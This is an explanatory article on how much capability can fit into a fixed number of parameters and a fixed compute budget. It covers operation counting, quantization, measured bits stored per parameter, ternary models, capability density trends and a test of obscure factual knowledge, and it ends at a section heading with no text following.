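# Limits on the capability that fits in a fixed number of parameters and a fixed compute budget

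## Parameters, operations and what a limit on capability could mean

A trained AI model is a fixed list of numbers, and it produces each answer with a finite amount of arithmetic on a chip that draws power. Researchers study how much capability can fit into a given list of numbers and a given amount of arithmetic, whether mathematics or physics sets a limit, and how far current models are below it. The answers matter for forecasts of AI progress because developers can improve a model without buying more chips, and the distance to the limit determines how long they can keep doing so. The work draws on information theory, the theory of computation, the physics of energy and heat, and many measurements of real models.

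Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (short words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. What follows applies to transformers unless stated otherwise.

### Parameters and precision

The parameters of a neural network are its adjustable numbers. Training changes them step by step to improve the network's predictions, and they normally stay fixed afterward. In a transformer, almost all of them are entries in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which the network multiplies the vectors that represent the text.

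A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each with two parts. The attention part updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each vector on its own. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook on training large models, counts 4D² parameters in the attention part and 3DF in the feed-forward part, where D is the length of each vector and F is a larger inner width, usually 4D. With F = 4D, a layer has 16D² parameters, a quarter of them in attention. If D = 4,096, that is about 268 million parameters per layer, or about 8 billion in thirty layers.

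Precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are formats of 16, 8 and 4 bits. Engineers can rewrite a model's parameters in 4 bits, a step called quantization, with a fairly small loss of accuracy, even though a 4-bit pattern can take only 16 different values and a 16-bit pattern can take 65,536. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, ran eight open models at all three precisions on three sets of 10,000 questions. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut the energy used by a factor of 3 to 3.5, and each halving of the precision lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. On one set of graduate-level questions, Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters scored 54.5% at 16 bits, 52.0% at 8 and 49.0% at 4.

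The smaller Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 48.5% on the same questions at 16 bits. The half-point gap is too small to rank the two models, and they take up similar amounts of memory. The model with 14 billion parameters takes 7 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and the one with 4 billion takes 8 gigabytes at 16 bits. One pair of models on one test is weak evidence, but it suggests that the total number of bits describes a model's size better than the number of parameters does. How much information each parameter holds, as opposed to how many bits are used to store it, is a separate and harder question.

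### Counting operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication of two numbers. (The similar "FLOP/s" is a speed, the number of such operations per second.) When a network multiplies a vector by a matrix, each number in the matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition. One run of the network, called a forward pass, therefore costs about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, and so

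FLOPs to generate one token ≈ 2 × parameters.

Training costs three times as much per token, for a reason that is easy to follow. After the forward pass comes a backward pass, which works out how the error would change if each number changed. For every matrix this takes two more products of the same size: one gives the correction to the matrix itself, and the other gives the signal that the layer below needs for its own corrections. Two FLOPs forward and four backward make six:

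FLOPs to train ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

This rule goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the same count. By this rule, training 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²² FLOPs.

Both formulas leave out the part of attention that has no parameters, in which the network compares tokens with one another. *How To Scale Your Model* puts this extra computation at T/(8D) of the rest, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At D = 4,096, it is an eighth of the rest for a text of 4,096 tokens and equals the rest at about 33,000 tokens. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reports that a fuller count for Meta's Llama 2 models was 12% to 20% higher than the short rule. For texts of ordinary length, the rule is therefore accurate to within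 about 20%, which is close enough when the open questions concern factors of ten.

Some models are also designed to use only part of their parameters for each token. A mixture-of-experts model holds many alternative feed-forward blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has 120 billion parameters but uses at most 20 billion for any one token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the number used per token determines how many FLOPs each token requires. A model of fixed size can also use more computation on a question by writing intermediate tokens before its answer (a chain of thought). Generating a thousand of these tokens takes a thousand forward passes. "Fixed parameters" and "fixed compute" are therefore different constraints, and a compute budget needs to be defined as covering training, a single token or a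 whole answer.

The 8-billion-parameter model from above, with its thirty layers, shows what changes with precision.

| | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the parameters | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| FLOPs per generated token (2 × parameters) | 16 billion | 16 billion |
| Parameter data read per token, one user at a time | 16 GB | 4 GB |

Quantization does not change the number of operations. Its savings come from simpler arithmetic and from moving less data between memory and processor. Measured energy use falls by a factor of 3 to 3.5, not far below the fourfold reduction in the size of each stored number.

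The table omits the computation and memory needed to attend to earlier text. With 8,192 tokens of earlier text, attention adds about 4 billion FLOPs for each new token. The model also stores two vectors per layer for every earlier token, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For this model and this text, the cache holds about two billion numbers, or 2 GB at 8 bits, half as much as all the 4-bit parameters. Many designs share these vectors within a layer to save space.

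### Measuring capability

Bits, FLOPs and joules have exact definitions, but capability has no definition of comparable standing. A model may translate well and do arithmetic badly, and there is no standard way to weigh one skill against the other. Averaging scores over a list of questions treats each question as equally informative, as *Position* (2025) points out in arguing that AI evaluations should be grounded in a theory of capability.

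Item response theory, a better method from test theory, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of those who answer them from the same set of results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, builds its Capabilities Index this way. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, and its scale is set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with degrees Celsius, the zero point is arbitrary, so 150 does not mean 15% more ability than 130. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which fits a similar scale for economic purposes, states that the origin and unit of its scale are arbitrary.

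The ranking of the models is more reliable than the distances between them, though not perfect. *Messier* (2026) fitted a scale to a different mix of benchmarks, and its ranking of 74 models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The evaluation organisation METR instead measures ability by how long a task a model can complete, in human working time. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Epoch's index can combine many benchmarks because it gives up such a plain interpretation.

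For limits on a fixed budget, three measures do most of the work. Each has a different weakness.

Loss in bits per byte measures prediction. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of one half, an ideal code needs one bit to record that token; at a probability of one in a thousand it needs about ten. Add up these bits over text that the model did not see in training, divide by the length of the text in bytes, and the result is

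bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × (average bits per token).

Plain text takes 8 bits per byte, so a model with a loss of 1 bit per byte could in principle compress it to an eighth of its size. A lower loss is better, but text is partly unpredictable, so no predictor can go below a minimum called the irreducible loss. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports a loss of 1.07 for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a sample of web text, and 1.27 for a 19-million-parameter model trained for at most half an hour on one graphics processor.

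Researchers report loss per byte because different models split text into tokens of different lengths, which makes losses per token hard to compare. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) shows that this doesn't fully solve the problem. For example, a model that guesses uniformly at random among the 256 possible bytes has a loss of 8 bits per byte, while one that guesses uniformly among 65,536 tokens averaging four bytes each has a loss of 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte, although neither has learned anything. The difference is much smaller for trained models, but small gaps between models with different tokenizers still deserve some suspicion.

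A benchmark score, the share of a set of tasks that a model gets right, is a closer measure of what people want from a model. But it cannot exceed 100%, and going from 40% to 50% may be easier or harder than going from 80% to 90%.

The remaining measure is the size of reference model, or the amount of training compute, needed to reach a given score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tracks over time both the compute that a fixed level of capability requires and the capability that a fixed amount of compute yields. The required compute is measured in FLOPs, so ratios between values are meaningful, but the result depends on the benchmark and the reference models chosen.

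### Bounds, estimates and records

Claims about limits also differ in how reliable they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, labels its statements as theorems, proof sketches, informal summaries or empirical laws, because readers easily mistake one for another. Claims about limits can usefully be divided into proven bounds, engineering estimates and measured frontiers.

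The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must release, is a proven bound. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics, and a machine can avoid it only by not erasing bits. By contrast, the claim that the present kind of chip could become at most about 200 times more energy-efficient is an engineering estimate by Epoch AI, which Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adopts. It rests on judgements about transistors and wires, and it could be too high or too low. A calculation that uses both the bound and the estimate is no more certain than the estimate.

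A measured frontier is the best result anyone has achieved so far. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an open contest to train the best language model in no more than ten minutes on eight H100 processors, with the parameters and training code together fitting into 16 megabytes. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) examine 2,037 of the submissions and report that the best verified loss fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte. That record proves 1.058 is possible within the budget but gives no reason to think 1.0 is impossible. Showing that a loss is unattainable takes a theorem, and the gap between the best record and the losses that theorems rule out can be very wide.

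### Effective compute and capability per joule

If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the operations, the developer gains as much as from doubling the compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calls this a doubling of effective compute. Effective compute is the number of operations used multiplied by the efficiency of current methods relative to a reference method. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOPs with methods ten times as efficient as the reference counts as 10²⁵ effective FLOPs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes the underlying assumption as Y = F(A × C), where capability Y depends only on the product of the multiplier A and the compute C.

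That is a strong assumption. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but notes that this single number doesn't distinguish computation that many chips can share from computation that has to run in sequence. It also doesn't distinguish reducing the compute needed for an old ability from gaining a new one, and progress on the former may well be faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds evidence that the multiplier changes with scale. By its extrapolation, two innovations whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured logarithmically: the move from an older network type, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a later rebalancing of model size against data. A multiplier measured on small models may therefore be wrong for large ones.

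With these cautions, effective compute gives capability a unit that fits into a simple identity:

capability per joule = (capability per operation) × (operations per joule).

The operations cancel, so the equation always holds. It is useful because the two factors have different limits. Capability per operation depends on algorithms, data and the contents of the parameters, and any limits on it would come from mathematics. Operations per joule depend on the chip and how people run it, and their limits come from physics and engineering. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold gain in each gives a hundredfold gain overall.

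An absolute figure for capability per joule would mean little, though. Doubling the operations does not double a score, so the ratio has a clear meaning only as the number of operations or joules needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, divides a system's power by its weighted score on a fixed set of tasks and derives a minimum for that ratio from the Landauer limit. The number would change with another set of tasks. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, call their bits-per-joule metrics "benchmark-relative rather than universal".

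Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured a similar product, the accuracy per joule of models small enough to run on local machines. It rose 18-fold over 16 months, with a factor of about 3 from better models and 5.9 from better chips. Accuracy per watt rose only 5.3-fold over two years, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 1.7 from chips, because newer chips also finish sooner, which accuracy per watt does not measure. The factor of 3.1 is the rise in the share of queries answered correctly, from 23.2% to 71.3%. That share can grow by at most another factor of 1.4 before it reaches 100%, which is a limit of the test.

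The hardware factor also depends on how fully the chip is used. In the same study, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model running on one Nvidia B200 processor used 6,449 joules per query when the processor handled one query at a time and 548 when it handled 64 together. The operations needed for an answer barely change with the number of queries, so nearly all of the twelvefold reduction in energy came from using the hardware more fully.

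## How many bits of information a parameter can hold

A list of numbers can hold no more information than its length in bits, and for neural networks this gives a proven bound. If each of N parameters has b bits, it can take 2^b values, so there are 2^(Nb) ways to set all of them. The parameters determine what the network computes, so a network of a given design can compute at most 2^(Nb) different functions. Now suppose someone picks one of 2^K equally likely data sets and trains the network to reproduce it exactly. One setting of the parameters cannot reproduce two different data sets, so the network needs at least 2^K settings, and therefore

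K ≤ N × b.

For 8 billion parameters at 16 bits, the bound is 128 billion bits, or 16 GB, which is simply the size of the file.

The argument needs data drawn at random. It fails for one particular data set because, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models*, a designer could write that data set into the network's architecture and need no parameters. The bound can also be far from what a network achieves, since many parameter settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two inner units of a feed-forward block, along with their connections, reorders the parameters without changing the output.

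### Why a bound needs the precision

Some older results give capacity per parameter and leave out the bits. The best known concerns the perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights that sorts inputs into two classes. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trace to Thomas Cover's work of 1965 the finding that a perceptron stores up to 2 bits per weight. The reason is again a count. Take P input points with no special alignment among them. A perceptron with N weights can produce

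2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

of the 2^P possible labelings, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. At P = 2N, the bracket contains exactly half of a row of Pascal's triangle, so the perceptron can produce exactly half of all labelings. With somewhat fewer points it can produce nearly all of them and with somewhat more nearly none, and the change gets sharper as N grows. Capacity is thus about two random labels per weight, at one bit each. The count allows weights of unlimited precision, so giving a perceptron more bits per weight cannot raise its capacity above 2.

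*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proved that a deep network can memorize n labeled points with about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if the points are at least a minimum distance apart. A million points would take on the order of a thousand parameters, which looks like a thousand points per parameter.

Their construction maps all the points onto a line and divides them, in order, into roughly √n groups. For each group, it writes the points' positions one after another into one long integer and their labels into another, and uses both integers as parameters of the network. Given an input, the network finds the right group, extracts the bits of its two integers piece by piece over many layers, and outputs the label that corresponds to the matching position. The network is only 12 units wide and about √n layers deep, with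 about √n bits per parameter, so its parameters hold about n bits in total, as the counting bound requires.

Vardi and colleagues also proved that a network that memorizes n points with n^(1−ε) parameters, for any ε between 0 and ½, needs about n^ε bits per parameter. More precision cannot reduce the number of parameters below √n. For networks with a fixed number of layers, however, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) showed in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* that a number of parameters proportional to n is enough and is close to the minimum.

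Real models store parameters in 16 or 32 bits, so they cannot use the long-integer trick. The amount of random data they can memorize grows at most in proportion to the number of parameters, but the constant of proportionality is unknown. The proofs show only that it is below 16 bits per parameter at FP16. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training can find solutions like theirs, so experiments are needed to measure how much data models actually store during training.

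### Measuring stored facts

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of fictional people. Each person has a name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun, all drawn at random from fixed lists. Because the lists are known, the amount of information can be calculated. It is about 47.6 bits per person, plus a few bits for the name, or roughly 500 million bits for ten million people.

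The models were variants of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters, and each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, usually in different wording. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the loss on the names and facts alone, ignoring connecting phrases such as "was born on", and calculated the minimum number of bits a model must store to reach that loss. A model that gives the correct birth date a probability above chance but below 1 therefore gets partial credit.

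The best models at each data size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use the stored facts to answer questions about the other half. Only models right at the limit of their capacity lost some accuracy.

Architecture made little difference. Models built like Meta's LLaMA and models with no feed-forward blocks reached about the same capacity per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet its capacity fell by only a factor of 1.3. Capacity follows the total number of parameters, even when most of them are unused for any given token.

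Training time made a large difference. With 100 appearances of each fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

### Measuring random strings

Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, so there was no general rule to learn and one string did not help to predict another. Each string has 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a string carries 704. If a trained model can encode its training strings in fewer than 704 bits each, the saving must come from information stored in its parameters. The idea goes back to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Morris and colleagues approximate it with the string's length when compressed using the model's predictions.

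"How much do language models memorize?" describes training GPT-2-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. The models memorized small sets completely. Beyond a certain set size, the total amount they memorized stopped growing. This maximum rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters, at a fitted 3.64 bits per parameter. The paper's larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, were used in a separate experiment on whether an outsider can tell if a given text was in the training data.

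Precision had a small effect on storage. Across model shapes, models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter at bf16, a 16-bit format common in training, and 3.83 at 32-bit precision.

As a check, Morris and colleagues fixed the number of strings and varied their length from 4 to 256 tokens. They predicted that a model would memorize either all the information in the data or 3.64 bits per parameter, whichever was smaller, and this prediction was off by 1.7% on average. They describe their capacity figures as lower bounds because gradient descent may not find the best parameters, but they doubt that longer training would add much.

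### Why 2 and 3.6 differ

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, since the two sets of models overlap between 1 million and 20 million parameters. The experiments differ more in what they counted. A model trained on biographies also has to learn sentence patterns and the lists of cities and universities, which Allen-Zhu and Li's figure leaves out. It must also retrieve a fact from a name, whatever wording surrounds the name. A model trained on random strings has only the strings to learn, and every bit it memorizes is counted.

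The experiments also differed in training length. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings in each. Their model with 6.9 million parameters reaches capacity at about 36,000 strings, so each string appeared more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for a biographical fact. Longer training could account for part of the gap, since going from 100 appearances to 1,000 doubled the facts stored, but Allen-Zhu and Li expected little gain beyond 1,000. Neither experiment separates the effect of training length from that of the other differences, and it is reasonable to use 2 bits per parameter for retrievable facts and 3.6 for raw content under very long training.

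Both results are measurements on particular architectures trained by gradient descent, so they do not rule out a 16-bit parameter holding 5 or 10 bits of information.

### Eight billion parameters and fifteen trillion tokens

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB, in a 16 GB file. At 2 bits per parameter it would hold 2 GB. The 3.6 GB figure is an extrapolation by a factor of 400 from the largest model in the random-string experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity grew in proportion to size up to 500 million parameters, which gives some reason to trust the extrapolation.

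Meta trained its Llama 3 model of this size on about 15 trillion tokens. Morris and colleagues put this text at around 7 TB on disk, but a token of English averages about four bytes, so the plain text would take closer to 60 TB. Seven terabytes is about what would remain after compression by a model with a loss of 1 bit per byte. The Llama 3 model can hold only about 1/2,000 of even this smaller amount, or an average of one bit for every 520 training tokens.

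Models this small for their data cannot memorize most of it. Random strings contain nothing else to learn, so as the data set grows, the model memorizes less of each string because its capacity is fixed. With real text, the model can also store rules that hold across many documents, and each rule takes up capacity only once. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with 64-token sequences of web text and found that memorization of individual sequences first rose with the size of the data set and then fell, as the model replaced it with knowledge that also helped on unseen text.

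Loss on unseen text rose as the information in the training data approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the data exceeded it. Researchers had already seen this pattern, called double descent, in many networks. Morris and colleagues suggest that generalization starts when a model has no room left to store examples separately and has to share information among them. The timing in their experiments fits this explanation but does not prove it.

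A model trained on more data than it can memorize still memorizes some sequences more than others. In a model with 20 million parameters trained on 65,536 sequences, the most memorized sequences contained the rarest words. Most of the top twenty contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the training data was mainly English, and the model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token.

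Allen-Zhu and Li tested how useless data affects the storage of useful facts. They filled seven eighths of the training tokens with biographies of people who appeared less than once on average. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, this filler cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20, although the model learned almost nothing from the filler. With 1,000 appearances, the amount stored was still lower by a factor of 1.3 than with 100 appearances and no filler. Filler that repeated the same few facts did no harm. Placing a special token before every useful biography, much like adding a website's name to a page, shrank the reduction at 100 appearances to a factor of 2. A model may therefore store far less than its capacity allows, depending on the data and how long it trains on them.

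### Removing the unused bits

If a 16-bit parameter holds about 3.6 bits of information, more than 12 of its bits seem unnecessary, and removing them would shrink the 16 GB file to 3.6 GB. Allen-Zhu and Li removed half of the bits by rounding their trained models to 8-bit integers and found no loss of stored facts, even in models filled to capacity. But rounding to 4 bits with GPTQ, a widely used method, reduced capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

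A 4-bit parameter has room for 2 bits of information, so the counting bound does not explain this loss. The more likely reason is that nothing in 16-bit training confines the information to the 4 bits that rounding preserves. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and rounded many of them further after training. The damage from rounding grew exponentially as the number of bits fell. It also grew with the number of training tokens per parameter, which suggests that rounding does more harm to a model that stores more information. Beyond a certain amount of data, further training made the rounded model worse, even though the original kept improving.

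This matters for current small models, which developers train on far more data than the amount that minimizes training compute for a given loss. Kumar and colleagues put Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model at about 2,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with a compute-optimal ratio of about 20. The quantized Qwen3 models lose a modest amount of accuracy, and versions trained on more data could lose more.

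The alternative is to train at low precision from the start, so that the model never relies on bits it will not have. Kumar and colleagues found that low precision then acts like a smaller model:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where P is the number of bits per weight and γ is a constant fitted to the data. Each bit removed costs more than the one before. Activations, the intermediate values passed between layers, have a similar factor of their own. If the cost of a training operation is proportional to its number of bits, the cheapest way to reach a given loss on these fits is to train at 7 or 8 bits and spend the savings on a larger model. Below 4 bits, the model would have to be more than four times as large to keep the same loss. At that point there is no memory left to save, since four times the parameters at 4 bits take up as much space as the 16-bit original.

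These fits come from models with 30 million to 220 million parameters, all of one architecture, and better training methods have since moved the optimum. *QuEST* (2025) presents a method that trains stably even with 1-bit weights and activations. It fits the same kind of law and finds 4 bits slightly better than 3 and better than every higher precision. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues' formula fits poorly for low-precision floating-point formats, and that adding training tokens to a low-precision model eventually harms it. The harm begins later in larger models and at higher precision. Theory offers little help in choosing between these fits. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) calls current understanding mostly empirical and starts with linear regression, which is far simpler than training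 a transformer.

The lowest precision in wide experimental use is ternary, where every weight is −1, 0 or +1. Three equally likely values carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, which is less than either measured capacity. Microsoft researchers trained a ternary model with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two versions of Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the released one and one rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ.

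| | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 16 bits | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 4 bits | BitNet 2B, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, excluding the token table | 2.6 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.4 GB |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 60.3% | 58.1% | 53.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8% | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 50.1% | 47.8% | 53.5% |

The ternary model does better than the 16-bit Qwen model on mathematics and following instructions, but worse on the exam that depends most on knowledge. It also scores lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with 33.6% against Qwen's 38.4%. Limited storage would produce this pattern, since 2 billion ternary weights can hold at most 3.2 billion bits. But Alibaba trained Qwen on 18 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as the ternary model was trained on, and that difference could also produce the pattern.

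Converting an ordinary model to ternary after training does much more damage. Ma and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that other developers had converted. It averaged 49.8% on eleven tests, against 60.7% for BitNet, which has a quarter as many parameters. BitNet's training still uses more precise numbers. It keeps a 16-bit master copy of every weight, rounds it to a ternary value for each forward pass and applies the corrections to the master copy. Many of the bits that a finished model can do without are useful during training because most corrections are too small to change a ternary value.

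Ternary models use slightly less than the 1.585 bits that each weight can hold. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) examined 29 ternary models with 99 million to 235 billion parameters and found that up to 51.5% of a model's weights were zero. The paper's code stores one bit for every weight to mark whether it is zero, and a sign bit only for the nonzero weights. This takes 2 − z bits per weight when a share z of the weights is zero. The sparsest model needs 1.485 bits per weight, or 1.61 including the 16-bit scale factors that each group of weights shares. Since the code reproduces the weights exactly, its size is an upper limit on the information they contain.

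A ternary model therefore needs more parameters than a higher-precision model to hold the same amount of information. It would need at least 18 billion weights to hold the 28.8 billion bits estimated for the 8-billion-parameter model. Those weights would take up the same 3.6 GB, but generating each token would take more than twice as many operations, though much simpler ones.

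## Which abilities fit into fewer parameters

A model with a few billion parameters can hold only a few gigabytes of information, yet developers keep releasing models of that size that match much larger predecessors on standard tests. Either the older models wasted most of their parameters, or the tests measure abilities that take few bits to store. Test scores and measurements of factual knowledge support different answers.

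### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, track the improvement of small models with a ratio:

capability density = (parameters a reference model would need for the same score) / (parameters the model has).

A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Reference models of every size do not exist, so the team estimated their scores in two steps. They trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on the text used for an open model called MiniCPM-3, and fitted the loss on the test answers with the formula

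loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Most models this small do no better than guessing on the tests themselves. The team therefore used larger MiniCPM-3 models and their training checkpoints to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a score. With D set to a trillion tokens, running both formulas backward turns any score into an equivalent number of parameters.

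The study measured the density of 29 open base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. It used five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (logical reasoning), MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks). Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By late 2024, Google's Gemma-2-9B and the 4-billion-parameter MiniCPM-3 had reached about 3. A straight line fits the logarithm of the highest density at each date well, with an R² of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The slope of the line shows that the maximum density doubled about every 3.3 months, which would cut the parameters needed for a fixed score by more than a factor of ten each year.

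The rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models, and the reference models here are not neutral. They come from the MiniCPM family, as does one of the densest models, and Tsinghua University, where half of the team works, lists MiniCPM among the team's own releases. Contamination is a more serious worry. Xiao and colleagues took scores from developers' own reports where they could, and many developers include exercises in their training data that resemble the test questions. This raises scores, and therefore density, without a matching gain in ability. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work.

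Density also doesn't account for the resources used in training. The amount of computation needed to reach a fixed score is a separate trend. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to more and cleaner text. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Their loss formula shows that adding text cannot raise density indefinitely, because more tokens shrink only the second term, while the first depends only on the number of parameters. Once the second term is small, density can rise further only if better data, architectures or training methods change the constants in the first.

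Shrinking a good model does not necessarily raise its density. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, and pruning removes parts of a network. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with their originals, including three made from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and two from Google's Gemma-2-27B. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The others lost a larger share of their effective size than of their parameters, possibly because their developers did not train them long enough.

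### Obscure facts

The founding year of a minor museum doesn't follow from anything else a model knows. If it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits, or between 2.5 and 4.5 parameters at the measured capacities of 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a preprint first released in April 2026 and later revised, tests whether newer models have become better at storing facts like this one. (This is not the Li who worked with Allen-Zhu.)

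The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when an institution was founded or a bridge opened. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author associated with them. Li excluded questions whose answers follow from a rule and assigned the rest to tiers using six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the total. A later check for ambiguous names left 1,311 questions for scoring.

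Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of model size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Part of this fit comes from Li's choice of questions that larger models answered and smaller ones missed. But the models used to choose the questions came from three developers, while the 93 came from 19, so the selection probably doesn't explain all of the fit.

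Larger models know the common facts and more of the rare ones. A tenfold increase in size adds 7 points on the easiest tier of questions, 30 on the fourth and only 2 on the seventh, where even the largest models answer few correctly.

To look for improvement over time, Li fitted the scores of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 with the formula

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × (months since January 2024).

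The fitted β₁, the accuracy gain associated with a tenfold increase in size, is 0.149. If effective size doubled every 3.5 months, a slightly slower rate that Li takes from later work on the Densing Law, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by 0.149 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5, or about 0.0129 per month. The measured monthly rise, β₂, is 0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. This is about 1.5 percentage points a year instead of 15, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

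Dividing the upper end of the interval by β₁ gives an effective size that grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year, whereas the Densing Law implies a factor of more than ten. The data therefore rule out rapid compression of facts, but not a modest improvement in how models store them.

Li also compared 41 mixture-of-experts models. Total parameters predicted the models' knowledge better (R² = 0.67) than the parameters active for each token did (R² = 0.41). This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled training runs. A developer can therefore add knowledge to a model without adding much computation per token.

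### What the fact test can miss

The study has one author, Li, at the company Pine AI. Li used the fitted line to estimate the sizes of closed models whose developers do not publish parameter counts, and these estimates are the study's best-known and least reliable results. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critique of the April version, cites that version's estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and the revised estimates in general are uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction. In a public reply, Li listed estimates for GPT-5.5 between 2.6 and 7.8 trillion, depending on how the scoring treats wrong answers, and wrote that he should have reported a range.

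Refusals also distort the results. A model that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that answers wrongly, so the score of a cautious model understates its knowledge. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus without extended reasoning are 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, then 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion for the next three versions. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats these figures as lower bounds. If newer open models refuse more often than older ones, refusals could also hide some progress in the time trend.

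The facts a model stores also depend on its training text. On questions about entities with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47% of the time. For obscure entities the difference was 4 points. Text about a famous bridge often repeats its name but seldom gives its opening year, so a model may answer wrongly because it failed to learn the year, even if it had room to store it.

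### Do skills compress while facts do not?

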